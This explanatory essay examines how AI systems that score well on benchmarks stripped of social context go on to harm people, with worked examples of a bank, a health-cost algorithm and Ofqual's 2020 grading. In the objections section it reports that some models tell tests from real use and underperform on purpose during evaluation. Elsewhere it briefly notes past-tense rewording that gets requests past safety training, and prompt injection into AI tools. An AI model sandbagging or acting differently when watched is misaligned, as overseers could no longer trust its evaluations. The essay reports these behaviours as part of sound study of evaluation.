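# Harms from deployed AI systems that were tested on tasks stripped of their social context

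## What counts as a decontextualised test, and when a harm can be traced to one

Before releasing an AI system, developers usually test it on stored questions or records with known answers and count how often it gets them right. Some systems have scored well on such tests and then harmed people in use. For instance, hospitals have used a model from the health-records company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that the model missed 67% of sepsis cases despite strong results in internal validation. It is hard to settle whether a failure like this comes from the way the developer tested the system, and the answer depends on how a few terms are defined.

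A model is the trained component alone, such as a language model that takes in text and produces text. A system is a model placed in an application, with an interface and a purpose. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. Deployment is the use of a system by or on real people outside a test. People it is used on, such as loan applicants scored by software, may never see the system.

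A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

A decontextualised task is a test item with a fixed input and a scored output that leaves out the people, the institution and the consequences of real use. Social context means who uses the system or is subject to it, for what purpose, under which rules and incentives, and how others respond.

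Suppose a self-employed plasterer asks a bank for £8,000 to replace her van. Her income varies from month to month, but she tells the loan officer about a contract that starts in May, and he types this into a notes field. The software shows a red score. The officer has twelve more files to review before lunch, and the bank requires a written justification if he lends despite a red score, but not if he refuses. If he refuses, the plasterer goes to a more expensive lender or loses the work. Brokers who fill in forms for other applicants are learning which answers turn a score green.

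In the test, this loan decision is a row of forty numbers labelled "repaid" or "defaulted". The developer runs the software over 50,000 old rows, pairs defaulters with repayers, and finds that it ranks the defaulter as riskier in 82 of every 100 pairs. That figure is correct for the rows in the file, but the test leaves out the notes, the officer's workload, the lopsided paperwork, the more expensive lender and the brokers. It also leaves out everyone the bank turned down in the past, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid and the developer cannot score a row without a label.

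Tests differ in how much context they remove. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a plain-language request. They found that 40.7% used constructed tasks at least in part, such as questions about an invented conversation. Other tests fall in between, such as one that has the model carry out real people's shopping requests on a mock website. Even a realistic task like the database query leaves out the people who would use the result and might misread it.

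Tests stripped of social context can still be useful. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) argue in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* that such tests give only narrow insights, but that testing a system by itself can reveal patterns that are unacceptable in any context. If the bank's software gives two otherwise identical applicants different scores because of their surnames, it has a defect that a tester can find without involving an officer.

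### Two ways for a good score to mislead

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures. Most of what people want to know about an AI system is a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as something that cannot be measured directly, as height can. For example, a bank wants to know who can afford a loan, but the label in its data records who repaid. A borrower who kept up her payments by falling behind on the rent is recorded as a success, and software that matches the label more closely reproduces that mistake more faithfully.

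The bank chose "repaid" as its measure because the database already had it, which is a common way to choose. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, observe that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from a broad concept to a measuring instrument without spelling out what the concept covers. This can produce odd tests. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, describe a test of harmful stereotyping in language models that scored associations between pairs of words, including "Norwegian" and "salmon". Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered evidence of construct validity.

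One check is whether scores on several benchmarks for the same ability correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on benchmarks for other abilities. This check is limited because scores can correlate even when the benchmarks all leave out the same things.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds in settings other than the test. A lending model's test score may mislead even when the labels are correct, because the bank has since started lending to delivery riders or interest rates have doubled. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) attributes such failures to changes in the inputs or in how inputs relate to outcomes. Open-ended conversation is harder to test because what a user types next depends partly on the model's last reply, the interface and the user's task, so a stored conversation does not establish what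 the next person will type. The paper concludes that an evaluator has to establish which population or process of interaction a test represents, and why the test suits the intended use. This is a demanding standard for a benchmark, and only 31.2% of the articles reviewed by Bean and colleagues compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

The best test data would come from a system's eventual users, but those data are hard to get before they start using it. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) acknowledges this difficulty and distinguishes realistic content from realistic style. A medical question can be plausible in substance and still use words that no patient would choose.

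Weidinger and colleagues use "internal validity" for roughly what others call construct validity. In the literature on trials, "internal validity" refers to whether the treatment, and not something else, caused a difference in outcomes.

### What each layer of testing can show

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort safety tests by how much of the setting they include. The innermost layer, capability, covers only the AI system and its technical parts. (By "AI system" they mean a pre-trained model, with or without tuning and filters, that is ready to go into a product. This is narrower than the definition above.) This layer includes benchmarks and adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to provoke a failure. A capability test can show that a chatbot makes factual errors or performs worse in another language, but not whether anyone believes the errors.

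The human interaction layer tests a system with people, through experiments, user studies and monitoring of real use. These studies can show whether people rely on a system too heavily, which groups it works for, and how actual use differs from what its designers intended. A single session can miss effects that build up only over repeated use, and watching individual users gives little idea of what happens when a system is used at scale.

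Systemic impact, the outermost layer, is the effect on an economy, on public trust in the media, or on something as local as the way one hospital provides care. The methods for studying it are pilots, staged releases, impact assessments and forecasts. A harm too small to detect in any one user can show up at this layer. But such settings are noisy, many other things change at the same time, and the direct effects may stay unknown until after deployment.

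At the invented bank, the 82 in 100 is a capability result. Watching officers work through files would show whether they stop reading the notes. Only a wider study would show that the brokers had made the score less reliable, or that five banks had bought the same software, so that one red score shut the plasterer out of all five. Testers can work on all the layers at once.

Safety evaluations of generative AI have mostly tested capability. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports that 85.6% of the safety evaluations in the DeepMind survey tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a different count, in which fewer than 6% of evaluations up to December 2023 accounted for human interaction and fewer than 10% for wider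 context. The figures do not match, and both are now almost three years old, but in both counts only a small share of evaluations covered human interaction or wider context.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried a similar scheme. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) uses model testing to confirm claimed capabilities, red teaming (adversarial testing) to stress applications, and field testing to see how people engage with AI in regular use. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Field testing includes users, but not obviously the wider systems around them.

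### Tracing a harm to its evaluation

A harm counts as traced when the record answers four questions.

1. What did the developer test, and with what result?
2. What did the setting add?
3. What harm followed, and on what evidence?
4. Would a test containing the missing element have shown it?

Suppose the invented bank finds after a year that it is refusing twice as many self-employed applicants as before, and that its officers no longer open the notes. The resulting harm can be traced to the test. The test result is on file, and the setting added a red score and paperwork that made refusal the easy choice. The bank's ledgers record the refusals, and letters of complaint show that some of those applicants then borrowed elsewhere at three times the interest rate. A trial in which thirty officers handled old files with and without the software would very likely have shown the change.

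Real records are rarely this complete. Reuel and colleagues reviewed 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources, and found that the developers' reporting on social impact was sparse and often superficial. People outside a company can't say what a test left out if they don't know what the company tested. The answer about the setting also has to name something specific, such as a quota or a form, because saying that the developer "ignored context" is true of almost every test and so doesn't explain any particular harm.

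The hardest question is whether a better test would have revealed the harm, because that test was not run. *Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation* (Berman, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that social impacts depend so much on the particular setting that predictions of them are difficult and unverifiable. Asking about a harm that has already occurred is easier than predicting one, but hindsight makes it easy to answer "yes". That answer is more credible if someone later ran the missing test and found the effect, or if a tester could have named the missing element beforehand.

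A harm that testing missed cannot always be traced to a lack of social context. In their 2025 paper, Weidinger and colleagues describe how a US database of reported side effects helped to reveal myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, chiefly in males aged 12 to 17. Vaccine trials already involve people, but too few to reveal every rare reaction, so adding social context would not have helped. Other harms are difficult to trace even in hindsight, and Weidinger and colleagues give the link between social media and teenage eating disorders as an example.

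If nobody tested a system at all, its harms cannot be traced to a decontextualised test, because there was no good result to mislead anyone. The remedy is to test the system. The case is less clear when a developer tested for something else, such as rude language in a chatbot that users then came to depend on. This harm counts as traced only if someone relied on the result to justify that use.

A company may also run a well-designed test, see a warning in the results and release the system anyway. In that case the evaluation worked, and the fault lies with whoever overruled it. Weidinger and colleagues address this with a separate demand that evaluations have real consequences.

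Other systems fail at their own narrow task, and a better ordinary test would have caught the failure. Mondal and Bhardwaj report that code-writing systems with high benchmark scores left security vulnerabilities in nearly 40% of their solutions. That is a serious gap, but a tester could find many of these vulnerabilities by scanning stored outputs, with no user or employer present. Their collection of cases (28 according to the abstract, 25 according to a later section) is therefore broader than a list of harms traced to decontextualised tests. It also includes students who finished tasks faster but learned less, where the complaint is mainly that they missed a benefit.

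### How far to trust the evidence

Only controlled experiments can directly show whether an AI system caused a harm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that, unlike a benchmark, a trial randomly assigns people to have or not have access to the AI and measures the effect on their behaviour, performance or wellbeing. Without random assignment, a firm that does better after adopting AI may have improved because its staff were keener or because it reorganised in the same month. Trials can still mislead if people in the control group secretly use a chatbot or the company updates the model partway through. Their results also apply to one version of a model and one group of people, and the volunteers are usually not the people who were harmed.

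Independent audits come next. An auditor can examine outcomes among real patients or applicants, but usually cannot rule out every other cause of those outcomes. Reuel and colleagues found that outside evaluators assessed bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than developers did.

The developer's own account ranks below that because the developer has an interest in how it reads. For the same reason, an admission deserves more trust than a reassurance. But the developer's account may be the only record of what was tested before release, so it can be the best available source on whether the tests left out social context, even though it is weak evidence of what caused the harm.

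An allegation in a court complaint ranks last as evidence. It is one side's version, written to win the case, and no judge or jury has weighed it when it is filed. A complaint may quote internal documents that the public would not otherwise have seen, and these can be important, but the plaintiff's lawyers chose the extracts. A court's finding after a trial is much stronger evidence.

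## Why good test results can leave social harms undetected

A developer can run a sound test, report the result honestly and still release a system that harms people. This can happen in three ways. The test may leave out the situations in which the system fails. The harm may come from what people do with an output, so no way of scoring outputs would reveal it. Or releasing the system may change the conditions the test depended on.

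Tests without social context are strictly unable to detect a harm only when it depends on how people react to the system, such as how a judge responds to a risk score or what tricks loan applicants invent next year. A stored test cannot include these reactions. When the harm arises in a situation missing from the test, the test could have revealed it if someone had thought to include that situation.

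### Situations that the test left out

People use any one system in many contexts. Let w stand for a context's share of all use, and f for the rate at which the system fails there. To get the overall failure rate F, multiply each share by its failure rate and add up the results:

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

A test score is also a weighted sum of failure rates, but each context's weight is its share of the test items. A context with no items has a weight of zero, so the system could fail there every time without changing the score.

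Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 10,000 single prompts, with no conversation before or after them, and finds no failures. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. By this "rule of three," the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate for single prompts is no higher than about 3 in 10,000.

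Now suppose that 5% of real use consists of long conversations and that the chatbot fails in 2% of those. Even if it never fails on a single prompt, its overall failure rate is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%. That is more than three times the figure the company might have quoted, and it comes to 100,000 failures in 100 million conversations. (The table counts a single prompt and its reply as a conversation.)

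| Context | Share of use | Share of test | Failure rate | Failures in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | 95% | 100% | 0% to about 0.03% | 0 to about 28,500 |
| Long conversations | 5% | 0% | 2% | 100,000 |

If the company ran another 90,000 single prompts without a failure, its bound would fall to 0.003%, but the 100,000 failures would still happen. Testing just 150 long conversations would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, because 3 ÷ 0.02 = 150. This extra test is small, but somebody has to think of it. Without it, even a company that knows what share of its use is long conversations can only rule out an overall failure rate above about 5%, because it can't rule out that every long conversation fails.

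The rule of three works only if testers draw their items at random from the use they want to describe. Red teams instead pick prompts they expect to cause trouble, so a search that finds nothing gives no numerical bound. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with contributions from over 100 experts, warns that a risk is not necessarily low because a red team did not find it. Results vary with who is on the team, how many rounds of attack it runs and which tools the model can use.

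Small changes in wording or format can amount to a new context. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request in the past tense got it past a model's safety training. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that a result in one format does not predict the size of the gap. These gaps are between tests, and the gap between either test and real use could be larger or smaller.

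The contexts a test does include often have little to do with how people will use the system. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) examined two benchmarks that researchers had come to treat as measures of general ability: ImageNet, for recognising objects in pictures, and GLUE, for understanding language. GLUE's developers informally surveyed colleagues, received 30 proposals and narrowed them down mainly on practical grounds, such as licensing. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India, so a model could do badly on images of Indian weddings with almost no effect on its score.

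Raji and colleagues compare benchmarks of "general" ability to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. They argue that adding more tests would not fix such a benchmark, and they are right, because the list of contexts it would have to cover has no end. A company with one chatbot and a known group of users has fewer contexts to cover, so adding 150 long conversations to its tests would be worthwhile. The paper itself defends benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks.

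### Harms that do not appear in the output

If a system produces the same outputs in two places but people are harmed in only one, any score calculated from those outputs will be the same for both, even if the test includes more items of the same kind.

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes software that estimates the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. Judges consider this score when deciding whether to detain the defendant before trial. The developer may guarantee that a court's treatment of different racial groups will differ by no more than some percentage if the court uses certain cut-offs for low, medium and high risk. But this guarantee applies only if judges consistently follow the software's recommendations, which they do not.

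Suppose the software recommends detaining 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two racial groups. The judge follows every recommendation for the first group, but in the second she releases a third of the people the software would detain. She therefore detains 30 of every 100 defendants in the first group and 20 of every 100 in the second. An evaluator who looked only at the software's recommendations would report no disparity.

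Selbst and colleagues conclude that fairness is a property of the court, not the software, so anyone who wants to guarantee it has to include the judge's decisions in the model. Their argument is about what a guarantee covers. It does not establish how often judges make disparities worse, and a judge could just as well correct a biased score.

The same gap exists for language models. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) separates first-order effects, the system's immediate output, from second-order effects, the longer-term results of using it. A benchmark can measure how often a system gives the most accurate answer, but measuring whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work requires a different kind of study. The paper suggests that the biggest weakness of benchmarking is that it doesn't account for how people interpret and act on outputs.

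The paper's two categories are rather coarse. A judge can override a score within minutes, while a change in how law firms train junior staff takes years. An afternoon's experiment would reveal the judge's habit but nothing about the firms. The paper also argues for a new way of evaluating AI without showing that this approach finds more harm, and it leaves methods for analysing contextual information to later work.

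### Conditions that the release changes

Stored records date from before the system was in use. If people behave differently once it is introduced, the records no longer describe the conditions it operates in.

*There Is a Blind Spot in AI Research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016) describes a study of a machine-learning technique for predicting which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. The technique worked well in most situations, but it recommended sending home patients with asthma, who are at high risk. The hospital had been sending these patients to intensive care automatically, so they rarely appeared in the records as people who needed further care. A test on the same records would have counted many of the low-risk predictions as correct, because the patients had received intensive care. A doctor who acted on those predictions would have taken that care away, though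 the paper does not report that any doctor did so.

Brokers cause a similar problem at the invented bank from the previous section. Suppose that in the old records, 10% of the applicants with green scores defaulted. A year after release, a fifth of the green scores go to people whom brokers have coached on the form, and 30% of those people default. The default rate for green scores is now 14%, although the software has not changed. In the formula, coached applications are a new context with a weight of one fifth. The developer could not have drawn coached applications from the old files, because those applicants applied before there was a score to coach them for.

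An AI system can keep looking accurate because its own use produces the evidence that confirms it. Crawford and Calo cite a 2016 study of Chicago's computer-generated "heat maps" of people likely to be involved in a shooting. The study found that the maps made the police more likely to target certain people but did not reduce crime. If officers then record more offences among the people they watch most closely, the next test against police records will make the maps look more accurate. Crawford and Calo do not claim to have shown this effect in Chicago, but they ask whether historical crime data drives overpolicing.

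Attackers also adapt. Before release, testers can try every known attack, but they cannot try one that someone will work out after studying the released product. According to a count by the security company CrowdStrike, cited in *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), attackers slipped malicious prompts into AI tools at more than ninety organisations during 2025. The paper overstates the problem by calling such attacks invisible to testing before release.

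### How the argument developed

Crawford and Calo wrote in *Nature* in October 2016 that hospitals and courts were already using AI systems, yet there were "no agreed methods to assess the sustained effects" on people. They thought the existing responses were useful but not enough: complying with rules and industry practice, designing systems around users' values, and debating thought experiments such as the runaway trolley. They proposed a "social-systems analysis" that would cover all the possible effects of a system on everyone involved. Nobody could finish such an analysis, and they named the disciplines that should contribute to it but gave no procedure.

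Crawford and Calo attributed the problem to a lack of methods. In 2019, Selbst and colleagues traced it more precisely to a habit of thought that computer scientists learn in their first course, describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. They argue that the habit persists because programmers value reusable code. The same method for sorting cases into two classes can be used to predict reoffending, loan default or poor performance at work. The more closely a developer fits a tool to one court's practice, the less useful it is to other courts, so including the social context makes the product harder to sell elsewhere.

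*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022), a study by a group at Google, reviewed 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision, of which 195 evaluated a model. Of those 195, 175 used test data from the same distribution as the training data, and only 53 used any other kind (some used both). Only 26 papers gave error bars. The sample consists of academic papers, so it does not show how companies tested products before release. Hutchinson and colleagues worried that developers would use these methods, which are suited to comparing learning algorithms, to decide whether a system was ready for use.

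They broke the borrowing down into six assumptions. An evaluator who makes all six is no longer asking how a system will work in its setting, but what percentage of test items it gets right. The right-hand column applies each assumption to the invented bank.

| Assumption | What the evaluator takes for granted | What this hides at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Only the results of using the model matter | Whether borrowers agreed to the use of their records |
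| Abstractability from context | Inputs, predictions and correct answers are enough | The loan officer's workload and the brokers |
| Input myopia | The inputs no longer matter once the model has made its prediction | Whether most of the errors concern self-employed people |
| Quantifiability | Effects on different people reduce to numbers that one can average | The difference between losing a livelihood and waiting for a new sofa |
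| Equivalent failures | All errors are equally bad | The difference between refusing a good borrower and accepting a bad one |
| Test data validity | The test items resemble future cases | The arrival of applicants unlike those in the old files |

Most careful evaluators drop one or two of these assumptions and keep the others. For instance, an evaluator testing for fairness may compare error rates between groups but still assume that the test data is a good guide to future cases.

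Hutchinson and colleagues also criticise the area under the curve, the type of score behind the bank developer's figure of 82 in 100. It averages performance over every possible cut-off between red and green. The bank uses only one cut-off, and the average does not show how many good applicants that cut-off turns away. For decisions about use, they recommend reporting two error measures side by side at a range of cut-offs.

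In a 2026 government-backed report, whose advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour in use. They write that the gap exists because many benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to measure, benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in the real world, and no set of tests can anticipate every failure. The report supports the general argument that tests can miss harms more than it supports the argument about social harms, because it concentrates on risks from the most advanced systems and leaves out bias and privacy, which the previous edition covered.

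Bengio and colleagues cite two studies of problems that benchmark scores did not reveal. In one, researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms appear only in deployment. The study supports a weaker conclusion, that the *usual benchmarks* missed these errors, since the researchers found them by testing for them. The other study examined more than 300,000 real medical interactions with models that had strong benchmark results, and found some unsafe or ambiguous replies. The 300,000 figure counts all the interactions studied, so it gives no failure rate on its own.

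### Five objections

Every test has to leave out some of the conditions in which a system is really used. Hutchinson and colleagues concede this and ask evaluators to acknowledge the assumptions they could not avoid. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) defends abstraction more strongly, arguing that organisations need it as much as programmers do. A caseworker and a data scientist in the same employment office could not work together if each had to understand every detail of the other's job. On this view, abstraction causes problems only when someone wrongly leaves out a critical factor. That is a good answer, but it narrows the case against tests that omit social context, because a critic now has to show that the missing factor mattered for the particular use. It also leaves open who decides which factors are critical. A developer, a caseworker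 and a jobseeker will have different ideas about this, and De Troya and colleagues treat the choice as partly political.

The evidence for the argument also comes largely from collections of failures. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) selected 283 cases from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, keeping those in which the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. Mondal and Bhardwaj also collected failures and describe the pattern as "systematic". If 30 systems pass narrow tests and then harm people, the failure rate is 3% if 1,000 systems passed and 75% if only 40 did, but a list of the 30 failures would look the same. Such a list can show that a kind of failure recurs across hospitals, schools and law firms, but estimating how often it happens requires a count of all the systems that passed. Collections of failures can also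 understate harm, because the databases omit harms that nobody noticed or reported.

So the objection defeats claims about frequency, but not the point about the judge. That point follows from what a score measures and would hold even if no court had ever bought the software. Hindsight is still a problem in any single case that lacks an earlier warning or a later test.

A further objection is that more realistic tests would often make no difference. Raji and colleagues argue in the 2022 paper that many deployed systems never worked. In 2015 the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for students in the UK who had sent someone else to sit their English exam. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, which lacked the expertise to check the results, began cancelling visas. Putting 97% of exams under suspicion was reason enough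 to doubt the method, without a study of immigration officers. In New York, a transit authority's pilot of facial recognition had a reported error rate of 100%. The authority went ahead with the programme anyway, and would have ignored a bad result from a more realistic test too.

Cases like these fall outside the argument because there was no good result to mislead anyone. Commercial pressure is harder to separate from it. Bengio and colleagues note that a company which delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors, and that much of the harm may fall on people outside the company. Such a company has a reason to choose a quick test on stored items, and if it does, the incentive and the narrow test are both causes of any harm that follows. *The Watchtower Imperative* goes further and calls developers' evaluation of their own systems "structurally incapable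 of ensuring safety". That is wrong if it means that developers' tests never change what they do. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But the companies had already decided to look for that danger, and pressure to release may matter more for harms that nobody expects them to test for.

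More capable models might make much of this unnecessary, but they could still respond only to the information they receive. A good enough chatbot could notice that a user has misread its answer, or ask about something the user forgot to mention. Such improvements would lower failure rates in many contexts, including some that nobody tested, and Bengio and colleagues judge that general-purpose systems are on the whole becoming more reliable. The bank's software, however, receives forty numbers about an applicant, and even a more capable version could not work out from them that officers have to justify making a loan but not refusing one, or that four other banks have bought the same score.

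Greater capability also makes test results harder to trust. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to behave differently in each, and in experiments some have performed below their ability during evaluation. It is unclear how far better models will close the gap between test results and real use. A developer that believes its model handles context well would still have to show this by testing it with real users.

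The last objection is that it may take less work to release a system, watch it and fix what goes wrong, because real users supply every context in the right proportions and no tester can. The invented chatbot fails in 0.1% of conversations overall, so reviewers would need to read only 3,000 randomly chosen conversations to have about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. But if they read one conversation in every thousand, people will have had 3 million conversations by the time the reviewers finish, and about 3,000 of those will have failed. If the company instead gave the chatbot to a small group and reviewers read all of the first 3,000 conversations, they would have the same chance of finding the problem after about three failures. The small group would have to resemble the eventual users, and the failures would have to be visible in the text.

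Fixing problems after release is more attractive when the company can undo the harm. A bad film recommendation wastes an evening, but a loan applicant who has lost her business will not get it back when the bank updates its software. This approach also depends on someone monitoring the system. *The Watchtower Imperative* cites figures showing that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor the AI systems they use, and only 9% of small firms do. Only 9% of the AI-based medical tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after release. These figures are second-hand, but they fit what Crawford and Calo called "deploy and comply" in 2016, in which companies try out systems on the public and make repairs after a scandal.

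Even a diligent company can monitor only what it records. The invented bank's monitoring leaves out the people it refuses, as its test did, so its data could show the software performing well for years while the bank turned away plasterers who could have afforded their vans.

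## Systems tested against a stand-in for what mattered

The invented bank wanted to know who could afford a loan, but its files recorded only who had repaid one. Hospitals and schools have the same problem, because their records rarely measure the need or merit they want to predict. They use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. A hospital looking for its sickest patients may not have a good measure of sickness, but its insurers know what each patient's care cost, so the hospital buys software that predicts cost.

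Spending looks like a sensible proxy for illness because sicker patients cost more on average, but it also depends on whether patients can reach a clinic, take time off work and trust their doctor. Software trained on spending learns the effects of all these things together with the effects of illness. The developer then tests it against spending too, so the gap between spending and illness never counts as an error, and the software can get an excellent score even when construct validity is poor.

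Suppose Carol and Denise are equally ill with diabetes, high blood pressure and early kidney disease. Each needs care that would cost $10,000 a year. Carol lives near the clinic and has paid sick leave, so she gets 90% of that care, and her insurer pays $9,000. Denise works shifts and takes two buses to the clinic, so she gets only 60%, which costs $6,000. The hospital offers a dedicated nurse to anyone whose predicted cost is above $8,000. Its software predicts both women's costs to the dollar, so only Carol is offered a nurse.

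If a patient needs care costing N dollars and gets a fraction a of it, her spending is aN. She qualifies if aN is more than $8,000, so N must be more than $8,000 ÷ a. A patient with Carol's access to care qualifies once she needs about $8,900 of it, while a patient with Denise's access must need about $13,300, or 50% more. Making the software more accurate would not help Denise, because its predictions are already perfect. The test would reveal the problem only if someone added a column recording how ill the two women were.

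### Health spending in place of health need

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex conditions extra help from nurses and more appointments with their doctors. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used. Outside researchers can seldom examine such software closely, but this team had its inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health records from a large academic hospital. They contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis.

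The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, all insured. The software used each patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict their total medical spending the following year. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically became candidates for the programme. For those above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider them for it.

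The software predicted spending well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, costs were $35,541 and $34,059. A tester who checked the predictions separately for each race would have found little wrong.

Black patients, however, were in worse health than white patients with the same scores. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol. The researchers inferred from an earlier study that the gap in blood-sugar control alone implies a 30% difference in death rates.

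The two results fit together because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients who were just as ill. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less among those with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Lack of insurance cannot explain this, since everyone in the sample was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes, including transport, work, childcare, and how doctors and patients deal with each other. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they were assigned a Black doctor. They do not estimate how much each cause contributed.

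The team ran a simulation to measure how much the bias affected selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Repaired software would probably raise it less, because it would have to predict patients' illnesses, while the simulation used the illnesses they turned out to have.

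The researchers also trained three new versions of the software on the hospital's data, changing only the label (the outcome the software is trained to predict). They tested each version on patients who were not in its training data. The table shows what share of all costs and illness the 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for, and how many of those patients were Black.

| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
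|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could defend any of the three versions on accuracy. The version trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and somewhat better at finding ill ones, but it nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. The choice of label therefore affected who got help much more than one would expect from the accuracy figures.

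Doctors had the final say over many patients and could have corrected the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors made up for a small part of the bias, but these figures are also consistent with doctors having made up for none of it.

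The researchers approached the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The two groups planned to include improvements of this kind in a future version, but the paper does not report that any hospital received that version.

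The link between the test and the bias is unusually clear here, because researchers later ran the missing comparison and the manufacturer reproduced it with data it already held. The evidence on harm is weaker. The audit shows who missed an offer of help, but not how missing it affected their health. The researchers had ruled out a large effect of the programme on the same year's health measures, since otherwise they could not have used those measures to judge the scores. The programme may still have helped people over a longer period.

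### A school's past results in place of a student's own

Students in England usually take A-levels at 18, and universities rely heavily on the grades when offering places. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19, so Ofqual, the exams regulator, used a statistical procedure to award grades instead. It involved no machine learning. The procedure was meant to give each student the grade she would have earned in the exam, and the main proxy was how earlier students at her school had done.

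Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. They put 37.7% of entries at A or above, compared with 25.2% in the 2019 results. Ofqual considered this implausible, and ministers wanted overall results to stay close to those of previous years. Ofqual's interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), explains how its model brought the grades down. For each subject at each school, the model started with the grades of the previous three years and adjusted them if the new students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors had. It then assigned the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. Except in small groups, the teachers' proposed grades had almost no effect.

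The report illustrates the first step with a school where 89 students had taken a subject over three years. Six got an A*, the top grade, and four failed. If the next class had 30 students with similar earlier results, the model would give about two A*s and one fail, before any national adjustments. The student ranked third could not get an A*, however good she was, and the student ranked last would fail without having sat the exam. If earlier classes had done badly because the school kept losing its physics teachers, the new class would get lower grades as a result.

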